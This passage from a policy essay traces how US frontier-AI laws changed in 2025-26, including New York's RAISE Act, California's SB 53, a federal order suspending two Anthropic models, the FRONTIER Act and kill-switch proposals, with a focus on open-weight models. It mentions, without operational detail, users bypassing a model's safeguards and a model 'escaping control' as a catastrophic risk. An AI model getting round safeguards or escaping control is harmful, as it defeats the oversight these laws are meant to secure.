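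Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect at the start of 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, summarises the final version.

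| Provision | Text of June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from one for over $5 million | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a risky model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal if the developer publishes the required report |
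| Protecting weights | Frontier models within the developer's control | Unreleased weights |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended law requires security only for "unreleased" weights, so a company doesn't violate this duty by publishing a model on purpose. Before deploying a model, the company must post a report that includes the model's intended use, restrictions on that use and a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. A model card, which many open developers already publish to describe their models, is enough if it contains the required information.

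The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so it can still penalise an open release, but only if the release breaks the developer's framework. If a company's framework says it will not publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it then publishes them, the attorney general can seek a fine. A company can avoid a fine by promising less or by changing the framework first. The state therefore checks whether the developer keeps to a limit that the developer sets on how dangerous its open models may be.

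### California's SB 53

Hochul's amendments closely follow California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls SB 53 the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and their rules on safety frameworks and reports are largely the same. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, compared with three in New York. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but New York's final law does not.

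CSIS's comparison of SB 53 with SB 1047 shows how much Wiener gave up. SB 53 drops the shutdown requirement and places duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also regulated auditors and companies that rent out computing power. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Developers now have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

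Legislators also dropped a proposal that could have affected smaller open developers. It would have required California's attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature after finding that companies with fewer resources, or well behind the most advanced ones, might create a substantial catastrophic risk. The proposal responded to one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, that small models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Without it, a company can publish a highly capable model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP without having any obligations under SB 53.

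### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government soon used a much stronger power than any in these state laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem.

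Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that with this order the department, for the first time, applied export controls to a model in its own right and not just to the code or weights behind it. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

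Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and ended the controls altogether four days later. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to give the government early access to future models for testing. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass of safeguards is.

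This kind of recall works only on closed models. Anthropic could cut off hundreds of millions of people because they were all using its servers. But officials had withdrawn a widely used product over a weakness they later judged manageable.

Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

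### The federal drafts of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, eight days before the order. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to judge whether the frameworks were good enough and whether the companies followed them. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office lists no power to block a release.

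The draft's support for open source is mostly for software rather than AI models. It would fund security work by people who maintain widely used open-source software, and require the largest AI developers to give those maintainers access to their models for that work. It also asks for a report on whether companies protect their model weights well enough.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the draft. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the computing used for later fine-tuning by the developer, and its duties increase with the developer's size:

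- **Any frontier developer** must publish a report before deploying a new model, or at the same time.
- **A large developer**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
- **A very large developer**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

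The FRONTIER Act defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. CAIP had told regulators in 2024 to consider the benefits of open models as well as the risks, but under the bill, a judgement that the risk outweighs the benefits would not by itself stop a release.

The FRONTIER Act deals with open weights more directly than the state laws do. It names "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new report if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. If a company sold access to a covered model and later decided to publish the weights, it could not rely on an assessment based on its own servers screening users. It would have to assess the open release and publish the results, but it would not need anyone's approval.

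The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made new findings. The company could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Anyone bound by the order who wilfully broke it could face up to ten years in prison.

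An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model by default, and new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and acted together with them. It probably wouldn't bind a stranger who already had the weights. A website that kept offering the weights after learning of the order is a harder case, because lawyers could argue about whether it was acting together with the developer.

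For open models, the power would therefore be useful mainly before publication, and the bill often gives the government little time to use it because a developer may publish its report and weights at the same time. Officials would get an earlier warning if the company first ran the model on its own servers, or if a licensed assessor had already found a problem and referred it to the secretary. The bill requires assessors to do so within 72 hours when the danger is imminent.

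The requirement that a danger be imminent also suits closed models better. Officials can wait until someone is close to causing harm with a closed model and then have the company cut off access. With an open model, the harm may come months after release from someone who has modified it, when an order can no longer retrieve the file. Officials who wait for imminent danger may be too late, but if they act earlier they may not meet the bill's test.

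The bill would make this the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to repeat the June order on those grounds would have to follow the new procedure, but they might still try to justify an export restriction on other grounds.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the bill was better than the earlier draft but still needed changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that people following the negotiations thought only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027.

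According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Congress in June to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay any that posed catastrophic risks. It proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the one in the state laws, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress became public on 16 October and disappointed many advocates. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the payment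 did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals the company had been making since June.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft. The imminence test would raise the same problem for open weights as in the FRONTIER Act. Because officials could rarely prove an imminent danger before a model's weights were public, the draft is also a poor example of a closed lab trying to outlaw its open competitors.

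### What caused the change

The 2024 election best explains CAIP's rewrite. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Green-Lowe said he had made the bill friendlier to them. The new administration was hostile to AI regulation in general. CSIS notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and that an order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge such laws.

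In California, Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 mattered more. He had asked experts to advise on a better law, and their June 2025 report stressed transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Senator Wiener then based SB 53 largely on disclosure. New York's governor used SB 53 as her model the following winter, so the veto indirectly influenced New York's law too.

The veto and the governor's amendments both followed strong opposition from industry, so it is hard to separate complaints about open weights from complaints about regulation in general. The changes in New York suggest that objections about open models were not the only decisive ones. Legislators removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which made open release difficult and which the AI Alliance had attacked. But they also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, and they had earlier given up compulsory audits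 and whistleblower protections. These other changes helped closed developers at least as much as open ones.

California's decision to drop compulsory evaluation also suggests that protecting open models was not the only reason for the move to transparency requirements, because an auditor can examine an open model as easily as a closed one. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes New York's changes to pressure from the technology industry, which included many companies with no open models to protect.

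The clearest effect of the open-source campaign is probably the disappearance of the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch". CSIS calls it one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Closed developers had less reason to fight the requirement because they could have complied with it fairly easily.

Strong Chinese open models are a poor explanation for the changes of 2025. If CSIS is right, DeepSeek's success first led New York's legislators to add a restriction. Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's bill would increase the American lead over China, because better security would make American technology harder to copy. Competition with China had more influence in 2026, when the White House promoted American open models abroad and left open weights out of its voluntary reviews.

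Funders' caution can't explain the RAIA either, since CAIP wrote it for Congress and published it while still operating. But it helps explain why nobody took up the cause after CAIP closed. The former member of CAIP's policy team knew of no other advocacy group still drafting laws as ambitious as CAIP's.

The advocates of permits showed little sign of having changed their minds about them. Green-Lowe settled for audits because Congress would consider them, and he still wanted officials to be able to block a model.

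The objectors may, however, have persuaded some of the experts who advise lawmakers. Rishi Bommasani, a main author of the 2024 paper on marginal risk, also co-wrote the report Newsom had asked for. Transparency requirements are a way to collect the evidence that was missing, according to that paper. CSIS describes the new rules as the product of "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on one law after another and moved towards similar answers. People could have changed their minds during that process without saying so publicly.

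### Tougher demands in 2026

By 2026 some lawmakers were asking for more than disclosure. Illinois approved a bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits. In Massachusetts, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI preferred a weaker version.

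After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was considering a process to release such models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order that followed in June made the process voluntary, but what Hassett described was close to what CAIP had proposed two years earlier.

Congress took up similar ideas in July. Tech Policy Press (2026) lists a bill from Senator Mark Warner to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, and the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The Lieu-Moran bill would allow emergency orders and require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers could still publish the weights of these systems if that duty covered only copies under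 their control, as in the final text of SB 1047, but not if it covered every copy.
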